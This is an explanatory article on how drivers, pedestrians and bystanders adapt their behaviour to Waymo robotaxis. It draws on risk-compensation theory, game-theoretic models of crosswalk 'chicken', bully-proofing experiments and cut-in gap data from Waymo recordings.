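# How Road Users Adapt to Automated Vehicles After Deployment

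## What behavioral adaptation is and why robotaxis provoke it

Behavioral adaptation is a change in how road users behave in response to something new on the road, when the people who introduced it did not intend the change. Robotaxis have caused many such changes on the streets where they operate. One of the smallest happens at junctions. A driver waiting to pull out of a side street sees that the next car coming has a sensor dome on its roof and nobody at the wheel. The driver would wait for an ordinary car to pass, but pulls out close in front of this one, expecting it to brake.

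Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, staged a version of this encounter on a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen people sat in their own cars at the roadside while a test car approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the moment they would no longer have pulled out in front of it. The same professional driver drove the test car every time, but in some runs it had a fake lidar (a laser range sensor) on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. In those runs, participants chose a smaller critical gap (the smallest gap a person would accept) and cut back in closer after overtaking.

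The researchers kept the driving the same in both conditions, so the most likely cause is what the participants believed about the car. The sample was small, at eighteen people, and although the overtaking was real, nobody actually pulled out at the junction.

### The terms

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, within a limited area and under limited conditions. The main American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of what we know about robotaxis in public use comes from Waymo's cars.

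The automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving while engaged: steering, braking, monitoring the road and responding to what happens on it. Cruise control and lane keeping do only part of that task and need a person to keep watching. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues class Waymo's system as level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. A level 4 system needs no human to take over within its stated limits.

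Those limits make up the operational design domain: the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the operator declares the system fit to drive. Operators change it, sometimes quickly. In a letter about a 2026 recall, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, noted that Waymo had tightened its weather limits as a stopgap while it worked on a remedy, and that every affected car had the change by 20 April.

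Remote assistance is guidance that staff send from a distance when a robotaxi stops or can't resolve a situation, usually without steering it. An assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the automated driving system still does the driving. People in the street have no driver to make eye contact with or shout at, and someone who stands in front of the car deals first with software and only later, if at all, with a remote employee.

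### Older evidence from seat belts and brakes

The standard definition of behavioral adaptation comes from a 1990 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*. It covers behaviors that follow a change to the road traffic system and that the initiators of the change did not intend. The behavior need not be dangerous, although researchers mostly study cases where it is. With a robotaxi, the difference between intended and unintended behavior can be small. Waymo's engineers want the pedestrian at a crosswalk to go first but not to stop looking, so only the second behavior would count as adaptation.

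The idea is older than the definition. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that US law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman argued that riskier driving and other offsetting factors had cancelled the entire benefit. His data over time suggested that some deaths had shifted from car occupants to pedestrians.

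In the early 1980s, the psychologist Gerald Wilde built a general theory on the same intuition and called it risk homeostasis. He proposed that each driver has a target level of risk, the amount they consider worth taking for speed or convenience. Drivers compare this target with the risk they perceive and adjust their behavior until the two match, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. In a safer car, they drive faster or brake later until the perceived risk returns to the target. If Wilde was right, safety equipment can reduce casualties only temporarily, and a lasting reduction requires drivers to lower their target.

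A little notation shows how strong these claims are. Leonard Evans's textbook *Traffic Safety*, which Science Serving Society publishes, separates the reduction in harm that engineers expect if nobody changes behavior from the reduction that actually follows. Write E for the expected reduction and A for the actual one. Then

A = (1 + f) × E,

where f stands for the feedback from human behavior. If f is 0, the device does what its engineers promised. If f is −1, behavior wipes out the benefit entirely, which is Peltzman's finding and Wilde's prediction. Values in between mean partial compensation: with f at −0.4, a device that ought to cut deaths by 20 percent cuts them by 12. Below −1 the device makes the road more dangerous than it was.

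Later evidence mostly contradicts the claim that riskier driving completely offsets safety gains. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, tested the claim on American seat-belt laws. Higher belt use reduced deaths by much less than NHTSA had estimated, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove more carelessly. Compensation also seems to depend on whether people notice the change. Drivers with anti-lock brakes rated their risk of collision lower than drivers without them did, and drove accordingly, whereas a stronger door beam gives drivers nothing to react to. The usual view today is that people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks, and offset more of it when they can feel or see the difference. A robotaxi's roof sensors and empty front seat make it a highly visible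 change to traffic.

### When the people who adapt are bystanders

In nearly all of this work on safety devices, the person who adapts is the one who has the device. A robotaxi has no driver who could respond to its safety by driving faster, so the people who can adapt are its passengers and the much larger number of people outside it.

When people adapt to the safety features of someone else's vehicle instead of their own, different people bear the risk. A driver who brakes late because he trusts his anti-lock brakes endangers himself first. If he cuts in front of a robotaxi, he is relying on another car's brakes, and part of the danger falls on its passengers and on whoever is driving behind it. The pedestrians in Peltzman's study were in a similar position, because they were endangered by how drivers responded to safer cars.

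Bystanders also learn about robotaxis differently from how owners learn about a new car. An owner has weeks of daily driving to find out what the car can do, while someone crossing the street sees a robotaxi for a few seconds at a time and otherwise relies on video clips and hearsay. But cars in one fleet run much the same software, so a person who has learned how one of them behaves at a four-way stop has learned something about all of them, which is not true of human drivers. Nobody asked bystanders whether they wanted robotaxis on their streets, whereas the owner of a car with anti-lock brakes chose to buy it. This difference helps explain why some responses to robotaxis have no counterpart in the seat-belt literature.

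### Reflexive drift and ordinary drift

Any system used in public has to cope with drift, the gradual departure of real conditions from those in which its makers tested it. Most drift on streets has nothing to do with robotaxis. Contractors dig up roads, cities repaint lanes, and new schools change mid-afternoon traffic. In late 2026, Waymo had trouble with lanes that road crews would have closed whether or not robotaxis existed. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the company told regulators of eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury.

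Reflexive drift is change in the operating environment that the system's own presence causes. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026, and has sometimes blocked them with his Toyota and with traffic cones. The test for reflexive drift is whether the change would have happened without the system, and these incidents would not have happened without the robotaxis.

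It is not always easy to distinguish ordinary drift in traffic from reactions to robotaxis. If drivers in a city accept smaller gaps than they did three years ago, robotaxis may have taught them to, or traffic may simply have got worse. To find out, researchers can compare the city with a similar one that has no robotaxis, or compare the gaps with those the same drivers accept in front of ordinary cars. Each kind of drift can also cause the other. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California's motor vehicle department responded to the construction-zone incidents by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. Roadworks, which are ordinary drift, thus led to an order that was a reaction to Waymo's own cars and confined the fleet to surface streets, where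 the pedestrians and cyclists are.

Engineers can study roadworks before launching a service by sending out cars with human drivers and recording what they encounter. Those recordings will not include drivers who cut in because a car is driverless, since that behavior begins only after driverless cars are on the road. Computer scientists have formalized this kind of feedback as performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it receives.

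### Five kinds of response

What people do about robotaxis falls into five kinds, which differ mainly in what the person is after.

Some road users take advantage of a robotaxi's caution, getting through a junction sooner because they know or suspect that the car will give way. Others adapt without noticing. After some months among cars that leave long gaps and brake early, they may follow a little closer or turn a little sooner. The two behaviors look identical on the road, and measuring gaps cannot distinguish them. Soni and colleagues write of "potential exploitation" of the technology, but their participants may just as well have thought the car with the sticker was safer and judged the gap on that basis, without meaning to exploit it. The difference matters because a fine might deter drivers who exploit the car but can do little about an unconscious habit. Such a habit might also carry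 over to cars with human drivers, who brake less reliably.

Attacks are different because the car itself is the target, and the attackers aren't trying to save time. People have smashed robotaxis and set them on fire. The Denver eggings were milder, and the district attorney's office doubted that a crime had occurred because there was no damage. Waymo disagreed, citing cars out of service and cleaning bills of up to $2,000.

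Passengers can misuse a robotaxi. A human taxi driver tells people to wear seat belts, refuses to take a fifth passenger and pulls over when a fight starts. In a robotaxi, cameras or remote staff have to do these jobs, or nobody does. The problem has become more pressing as the range of riders has widened. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that 13-to-17-year-olds can ride in eight cities on an account linked to a parent's, and that a teenager may bring up to three others in that age group.

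Political opponents of robotaxis try to change the rules instead of interfering with the cars on the road. Residents complain to the council, drivers who fear losing work lobby the legislature, and cities ask the state for powers they lack. Changing a rule takes longer than disabling a car by putting a traffic cone on its hood, but a rule applies to every car at once. These kinds of response overlap when, for example, an activist disables a robotaxi in front of a television crew to campaign against the company.

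### How many people now meet a robotaxi

The more often road users encounter robotaxis, the faster they can learn about them from experience. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. The rest were driven in Austin and Atlanta, so the total appears to leave out the newer cities.

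Press reports have been unclear about the date to which Waymo's mileage applies. On 3 December 2026, Stumpf reported that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles and was adding 4 million a week. The total matches the one Waymo published in September for the period through the end of June, so it was five months out of date. The weekly figure is better supported. Waymo stated it in June, when its published count was just over 220 million miles through March (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). The count then rose to 271 million by the end of June, or about 3.9 million miles a week. If that pace held through the autumn, the true total in early December was about 360 million.

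Ridership has also grown quickly. Waymo (2026) announced more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February. By June the company claimed more than 500,000, and in October Alphabet said the service operated in 15 US cities and was targeting over one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. Reports in early December still used the June figure, so it is unclear how close Waymo has come to the target.

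Firmer data from California's regulator, summarized in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Other road users encounter empty robotaxis too, so ride counts understate how often these encounters happen.

Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, which TecnoAndroid takes to be every robotaxi the company has on American roads. A June recall covered 3,871, but NHTSA listed only fifth-generation systems in that one, so comparing the two numbers does not give a reliable growth rate. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027. These figures exclude American competitors such as Tesla and Zoox, and the robotaxi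 fleets in China.

Exposure is therefore very uneven. Drivers in San Francisco have had years to form a view of robotaxis, while drivers in Denver have had a few months. But people react to these cars even before they have experience with them. The Dutch participants changed their gaps in response to a sticker and a plastic sensor, in a country with no robotaxi service, and people in Denver began throwing eggs at the cars in the same month as the first public rides. In both cases, people acted on what they already believed about such cars. Repeated encounters let them test those beliefs, and a driver who pulls out in front of a robotaxi and sees it brake has good reason to do it again.

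## Why a car that always yields invites others to go first

The surer a driver is that the next robotaxi will also brake, the more reason the driver has to go first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this relationship exact. The usual starting point is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing.

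### Chicken at a crosswalk

In this version, a pedestrian at a crosswalk with no traffic light replaces one of the drivers. The pedestrian can cross or wait, the car can yield or drive on, and each side chooses before seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell below is the outcome's value to the pedestrian, and the second is its value to whoever controls the car. The values are arbitrary. Crossing first saves the pedestrian a little time, but stepping in front of a car that does not stop is far worse than waiting.

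| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | +1, 0 | −19, −19 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, +1 |

If the car is going to yield, the pedestrian does better to cross (+1 against 0). If it is going to drive on, waiting is better (0 against −19). A pedestrian who doesn't know which will happen has to weigh the two. Call p the probability that the car yields. Crossing is then worth, on average,

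p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−19) = 20p − 19,

and waiting is worth 0. Crossing is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 19/20, or 95 percent.

A human driver might be looking at a phone, so a sensible pedestrian may put p below 95 percent and wait. If the pedestrian knows that a car always yields, p is 1, crossing is worth +1, and the best reply is to cross every time. The car's best reply to a crossing pedestrian is to yield, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. The table contains a second one, in which the car drives on and the pedestrian waits, and many busy streets work that way today. An engineer who programs the car to yield every time removes the second equilibrium, so the pedestrian can always go first.

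The 95 percent threshold comes from the arbitrary value of −19 for being hit. If being hit is L times as bad as the time saved is good, the threshold is L/(L + 1), which is 99.9999 percent when L is one million. The argument therefore requires people to be almost certain that the car will stop, or to believe that a mistake would do them little harm. A car that yields only somewhat more reliably than a human driver is not enough.

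### Millard-Ball's prediction for cities

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in 2016), Adam Millard-Ball analyzed how this game of chicken would affect cities. He explained in a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that pedestrians on most streets give way even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. Automated cars would remove that doubt, so people could cross "with impunity".

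The prediction assumes that automated cars avoid risk, obey traffic law to the letter, and have enough room to brake. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, published in Maclean's, attributes this caution to liability. Volvo and Google had already promised to accept responsibility for collisions involving their vehicles, which gave them a strong reason to build cars that avoid hitting anyone. The prediction also assumes either that pedestrians recognize an automated car or that there are "sufficiently few human drivers in the mix", in the words of Millard-Ball, quoted in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* (Huseyin, 2016).

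Millard-Ball described three ways cities might change. In the first, which he called pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, and cars drop passengers at the edge of the center because driving through it takes too long. In the second, the authorities use fences and jaywalking tickets to maintain traffic speeds. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that liability for collisions would fall mainly on the pedestrian who broke the rules. In the third, people keep driving themselves because a human driver can still make pedestrians yield and so arrives sooner. He suggested that none of the three might fully prevail.

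In his third scenario, caution puts automated cars at a strategic disadvantage. They lose time at every contested crossing, and some buyers decide against them because reading email on the way isn't worth the delay. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for the passenger, it would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He told The Register for *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that self-driving cars would still be viable in cities, but slower.

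Millard-Ball's argument was theoretical and did not draw on observations of pedestrians near automated cars. The claim that slow trips would discourage adoption also fits a private buyer better than a robotaxi passenger, who has usually already decided not to drive and may compare the robotaxi with a human-driven taxi. Waymo's growth does not refute the claim, because Millard-Ball had in mind streets where most cars drive themselves, and a few thousand robotaxis spread over about 15 cities are far from that. The effect would also limit itself, because if slow trips discourage people from using automated cars, human drivers remain common, and pedestrians who can't tell the two apart still have a reason to wait.

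### Chicken played one step at a time

The table treats crossing as a single irrevocable decision, but a pedestrian who has stepped off the curb can step back, and a car can slow down gradually. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and co-authors, 2018) models this with a game called sequential chicken. Two players approach the same spot along lines of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each player loses a little for every turn the trip takes, and both lose much more if they reach the spot together.

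Write v(y, x) for what the game is worth to the players when the car has y squares left and the pedestrian has x. A single turn is then a small game of chicken whose four outcomes are the positions it can lead to:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The game ends when one player gets through or both crash, and the value of each outcome is known, so a computer can work backward from there to find the best strategy for every position. When the players are equally matched and equally far away, the best strategy is for each to choose at random whether to slow down. The probability of slowing is low at first and rises toward one half per turn as they get closer. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster player goes first. Someone has almost certainly given way by the last square,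 but a small probability of collision remains even when both play their best strategy.

If a car always yields, pedestrians learn over repeated encounters that they can go first, and in a busy place the car stops making progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The crosswalk table shows how often the car must refuse to yield to prevent it. With a loss of 19, the pedestrian waits if the car refuses more than one time in twenty, and with a loss of one million, about one refusal in a million is enough. If a fleet provided 500,000 rides a week, each with two contested crossings, a refusal rate of one in a million would mean that the software deliberately did not stop for a person once a week on average.

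Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, accept that cars should not operate this way. They point out that the law might treat a death that programmers had planned for as premeditated murder. But the equations work just as well with milder penalties that the car imposes more often. Their suggestions include sounding the horn, spraying water at people who deliberately block the way, and driving close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable.

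To use the model, researchers need to know how much delay people will accept to avoid a collision, and experiments have produced very different results. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) had sixteen people play it in pairs as a board game, in some rounds for chocolates. The players cared more about saving time than about avoiding crashes, and they crashed more often when they could win chocolate. When pairs of volunteers walked toward each other in a laboratory, they behaved as if a collision was as bad as losing about three seconds. People facing a simulated car in virtual reality behaved as if no amount of time saved could make up for being hit.

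*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real automated vehicle, a small one-seater that moved at 0.2 meters per second. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to roughly match its speed. They yielded more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts, and the best fit again treated a collision as being as bad as losing three seconds. Under the threshold rule, someone with that valuation who stands to save one second should go ahead if the vehicle is more than 75 percent likely to yield.

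Nobody would accept a leg injury to save three seconds. The participants knew that the vehicle was slow and that a person on board could stop it, and they may have been partly avoiding closeness to the vehicle rather than contact with it. Three crossings ended in an emergency stop, and the pedestrians involved said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This supports, on a very small scale, the argument that a car that always yields invites others to go first, because these pedestrians took more risk knowing that someone could stop the vehicle. The experiment can't show whether occasionally refusing to yield improves matters, because no participant faced a vehicle that always yielded.

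### A car that punishes bullies

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports such a comparison for drivers, run at Brown University as an online game. Participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, steered a car across a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. Each played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In every round, one car started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way. This was the participant's car half the time.

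Eighteen participants played against a cautious car. It tried to cross if it was closer to the bridge, but backed off when the participant drove on. The researchers counted a round as bullying when a participant forced the car off the bridge and finished first although the car had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out. The other 37 participants played against a car that began in the same way but, after any round in which the participant bullied it, spent the next round punishing them. If the participant then behaved, the car went back to cooperating.

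Cooper and his co-authors had to decide how harsh the car's punishment should be. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, chooses the best response. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) treats human drivers as the leader in real traffic, because they know in advance that the automated car will keep to its safety limits. Cooper's team made the car the leader instead. The car would have gained most by taking the bridge first every time, but that would have made it the bully. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever, which would also have greatly reduced the car's own gains.

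A Stackelberg punishment lies between the two. It is the strategy that earns the leader the most among all those that hold the follower's payoff to a chosen cap. In symbols, the leader picks the strategy π that maximizes

V_leader(π, best reply to π), subject to V_follower(π, best reply to π) ≤ θ,

where V is a player's expected payoff and θ is the cap. The researchers set θ at two cents. To keep to it, the car crawled onto the bridge, stood in the way for 18 seconds and then drove off, honking throughout. In the simplified game that they used for the calculation, going first was worth about 12 cents to the human and going second about 10, so bullying gained roughly two cents and the punishment cost at least eight.

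About 15 percent of participants in each group never bullied the car. In the group with the cautious car, all 16 people who bullied it once did it again, and many then did so at every opportunity. In the punishment group, 14 of the 31 who bullied the car stopped after one offense, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016), and most of the group stopped within a few rounds. Only 32 percent of the group with the cautious car called their own driving fair, against 73 percent of the punishment group, so the first group knew it was treating the car unfairly.

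This was a paid game without physical danger. Because the cautious car always backed off, participants no longer risked the −19 payoff and chose only between being polite and gaining a couple of cents. The result shows that most people will exploit a car that is certain to yield when they risk nothing by it, but it is weak evidence of how many would do so if they risked injury or damage to their cars. The horn also complicates the result, because participants did not understand why the car was behaving oddly without it, and the experiment did not separate the horn's effect from that of the delay.

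The punishment would also be hard to carry out on a street. It worked because the same person met the same car again a few seconds later. A robotaxi would have to recognize a driver it had met last week, and blocking him would hold up everyone behind. More assertive driving software is a simpler remedy and needs no memory of past encounters. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* provides supporting evidence from an experiment with chatbot-like programs. People cooperated with programs designed to be fair about as much as with other people, but significantly less with programs that cooperated unconditionally.

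### Why people may wait anyway

The argument depends on people recognizing automated cars, which is less of a problem now than it was in 2016. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reported Millard-Ball's own caveat that, while automated cars spread slowly, people might not know which cars a computer is driving and might wait to be sure. But Waymo cars have clearly visible sensors, and a fake sensor and a sticker were enough to make drivers in the Dutch experiment accept smaller gaps. The caveat applies more to private automated cars that look like any other car.

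A pedestrian can recognize the car without knowing whether it has noticed them. Their decision depends on their own estimate of p, and a child behind a parked van or a person in dark clothes at night has reason to doubt that the car has seen them. The car also needs room to stop. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assume braking at 2.5 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car traveling at 30 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop once it starts braking, while a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 26. Harder braking shortens both distances, but even an automated car can't stop in time for someone who steps out three meters ahead.

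Some people also hold back because pushing in is rude. How far such norms protect a machine seems to depend on the country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used a game in which one player takes a risk by trusting the other, who can then share the gains or keep everything. Among Americans in the second role, 75 percent shared with a human who had trusted them, compared with 34 percent who shared with an AI player. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited the AI player also felt guiltier than Americans who did so (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). *Algorithm exploitation* by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI players to be as cooperative as humans but still exploited them more. None of these games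 involved traffic, where a robotaxi may carry a passenger whom the delay would annoy.

The law can change the payoffs directly. In the crosswalk table, a guaranteed fine worth more than +1 would make the pedestrian wait even when p is 1. Michieli and Badia modeled a similar change for a cyclist at a crosswalk. At first, riding across in front of an automated car that stopped was worth 20 to the cyclist, while giving way was worth 3 if the car also stopped and 5 if it drove on. They then added a fine of 15 and gave the car priority. In the new equilibrium, the cyclist gives way and the car drives on.

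The fine has less effect than it appears to. It lowers the value of riding across to 5, which is still better than 3. The result changes completely because the paper also raises the value of giving way to 15 and 18, on the grounds that giving way is now correct. With the fine alone, the paper's numbers produce an ordinary game of chicken, which either side can win. The paper also assumes that every offender pays the fine, which no police force can guarantee.

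Human drivers nearby may be the strongest deterrent to stepping out in front of a robotaxi. On a two-lane street, the pedestrian needs the cars in both lanes to stop. If the robotaxi is certain to yield and the driver in the next lane is 80 percent likely to, the chance of crossing safely is 80 percent. That is well below the 95 percent threshold, so the robotaxi's caution doesn't help the pedestrian.

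### How much depends on the share of automated cars

If people can recognize automated cars, the argument applies even to a single robotaxi on an otherwise empty street. A larger share of automated cars makes such encounters more common and leaves fewer human drivers in the next lane, but it doesn't change the choice people face when they meet any one of these cars.

If people can't tell the cars apart, the share matters a great deal. Let s be the share of automated cars, all of which yield, and h the probability that a human driver yields. The pedestrian then faces p = s + (1 − s) × h, and crossing pays when

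s > (0.95 − h) / (1 − h).

If human drivers yield half the time, automated cars must make up more than 90 percent of traffic before crossing is worth the risk to a pedestrian. If human drivers yield 80 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 75 percent. More realistic stakes raise these thresholds sharply. If being hit is 9,999 times as bad as the time saved is good, and human drivers yield 80 percent of the time, they are "sufficiently few", in Millard-Ball's phrase, only when they drive fewer than one car in 2,000.

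Real pedestrians differ in how hurried and how fearful they are, so those in a city would not all start crossing on the same day. The formula still implies a danger during the transition. In the example with a threshold of 75 percent, no pedestrians cross until the share of automated cars passes that level. Once it does, they all cross, and in one crossing in twenty a human driver fails to stop. The risk then falls as the remaining human drivers disappear.

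In Michieli and Badia's simulations, collisions only decline as the share of automated cars rises, because the cyclists always know which kind of car is coming and stay careful in front of human drivers. But researchers who model mixed fleets warn in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that the inconsistency between automated and human driving could cause more crashes during the transition. Which of them is right depends largely on whether people who have learned to step out in front of robotaxis stay careful around human drivers.

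## What drivers do around automated cars

Drivers who change lanes in front of a Waymo car leave it about two meters less room than they leave a human driver. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) bases this figure on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings that Waymo's cars made in several American cities. The cars' sensors track surrounding vehicles, so the recordings also show drivers cutting in front of human drivers in the same traffic.

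The researchers' software searched 25,906 recordings from highways and main roads for cut-ins, in which a car moves over from the next lane and ends up close ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. When the merging car entered the lane, the median distance from its rear bumper to the front of the car behind was 7.58 m for Waymo cars and 9.57 m for human-driven cars.

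| Gap at entry | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers left a gap of under 10 m in 68.0 percent of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, compared with 51.8 percent of cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars. But gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo car, which is odd if drivers are simply bolder around it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car's reliable braking keeps gaps from getting that small. Human drivers also vary more than Waymo's software does. Some follow very closely and others stay far back, which would produce more very short and very long gaps ahead of them.

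The gaps in the two groups of cut-ins overlap a great deal. If you picked one cut-in at random from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57 percent of the time.

Speed does not explain the difference. Cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car happened at higher speeds, where drivers would normally leave more room. Among cut-ins where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 m ahead of the Waymo car and 9.25 m ahead of other cars. A car at 50 km/h covers those distances in 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

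### Which car was faster

A short gap is much less dangerous if it is growing. In the data from Alhuraish and colleagues, the Waymo car was catching up with the merging car in only 61 of 706 cases, so the merging car must have been at least as fast in the other 91.4 percent. The median speed difference, defined as the merging car's speed minus that of the car behind, was plus 6.9 km/h. In one passage, however, they contradict this by writing that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the merging car in 91.4 percent of cases.

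The paper also treats the speed difference as a sign of aggression, because drivers "approach" the Waymo car faster. But a driver who is already in front and going 6.9 km/h faster is pulling away, adding almost 2 m to the gap every second. Ahead of human-driven cars, the median speed difference was only 3.8 km/h. If these speeds held, the typical gap ahead of the Waymo car would become the larger of the two after a little over two seconds. Some of the two-meter shortfall in the gap ahead of the Waymo car may therefore reflect good judgment, since a faster car can safely merge closer. The speed-matched check doesn't rule this out, because it matched the speed of the car behind, not the speed difference between the two cars.

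The one cut-in that the researchers describe in detail is more alarming. The merging driver braked after entering the lane, the gap shrank from 12 m to 5 m, and the time to collision (how long until the cars would touch if neither changed speed) fell to 1.1 seconds. The researchers call this case representative, but the Waymo car was closing in on the merging car as it entered the lane, which happened in fewer than one case in ten.

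Another of their figures can't be right as defined. They report the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance during each lane change, including the moment of entry, so this minimum can't be larger than the gap at entry. Yet its median is 12.10 m for the Waymo car and 13.21 m for human-driven cars. These medians exceed the entry gap by 4.5 m in one group and 3.6 m in the other, roughly the length of a car. The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured the minimum between the centers of the cars and the entry gap between their bumpers. The median minimum distance differs by only 1.1 m between the groups.

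The lane changes are also suspiciously quick. Their median duration is 0.6 seconds, just above the software's 0.5-second minimum, whereas the one lane change described in detail took 2.5 seconds. The software may have timed only the last part of the maneuver, or counted some cars drifting within their lane as changing lanes.

We can't tell from these data whether drivers cut in front of Waymo cars more often than in front of other cars. The software found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars, but each recording contains one Waymo car and usually many others. The way the Waymo car drives probably affects the number of cut-ins too. In *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) fitted curves to the time headways (the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point) in another set of Waymo recordings. Their curves imply a median of about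 3.5 seconds for the Waymo car and 2.7 for human drivers. A longer gap lets other drivers move in without being pushy, so the cut-ins in front of Waymo cars may involve a different mix of drivers and situations than those in front of human-driven cars.

### Recordings from before 2021

The cut-in paper appeared in May 2026, but it describes driving from before 2021. Waymo released the recordings in 2021 and has since added maps and other sensor data to the same 103,354 clips, but no new driving (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*). When the recordings were made, Waymo's cars still had a person behind the wheel almost everywhere outside the Phoenix area. Most of the drivers who cut in therefore did so in front of a car with someone in the driver's seat, and few can have encountered Waymo's cars often.

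Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the clips resemble later traffic. In January 2023 they filmed commercial robotaxis from a helicopter in Phoenix and neighboring Chandler. When a light turned green, robotaxis waiting in line set off about two seconds after the car in front, sooner than any Waymo car in the older clips. The clips also contained too few short headways and too little sharp braking. Human drivers seemed slow in the clips too. The second car in a queue followed the first after an average of 2.89 seconds, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that used traffic cameras.

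One reason for the mismatch may be how Waymo processes its recordings. Its software estimates a car's position at each moment partly from later sensor data, which smooths the car's path but can erase abrupt movements. Newer driving software and different streets could also explain the mismatch, and the researchers say they can't separate these causes. Their Phoenix sample included only seven robotaxis starting behind another car and ten human drivers starting behind a robotaxi. They found no significant difference between those ten drivers and the older clips.

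Smoothing applies to both kinds of cut-in, so it is unlikely to have produced the two-meter difference by itself. But the measurement errors may not be equal. A Waymo car's own position is measured precisely, while measuring the gap between two other cars, up to 75 m away, requires estimating both positions. Larger errors would spread out the measured gaps between those cars, and could account for some of the extra cases under 5 m and over 10 m.

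### When drivers believe the car is automated

The Dutch field test avoids these problems because the test car drove the same way whether or not it was disguised as an automated car. However, the test was much smaller, and its participants were all men, mostly from science and engineering.

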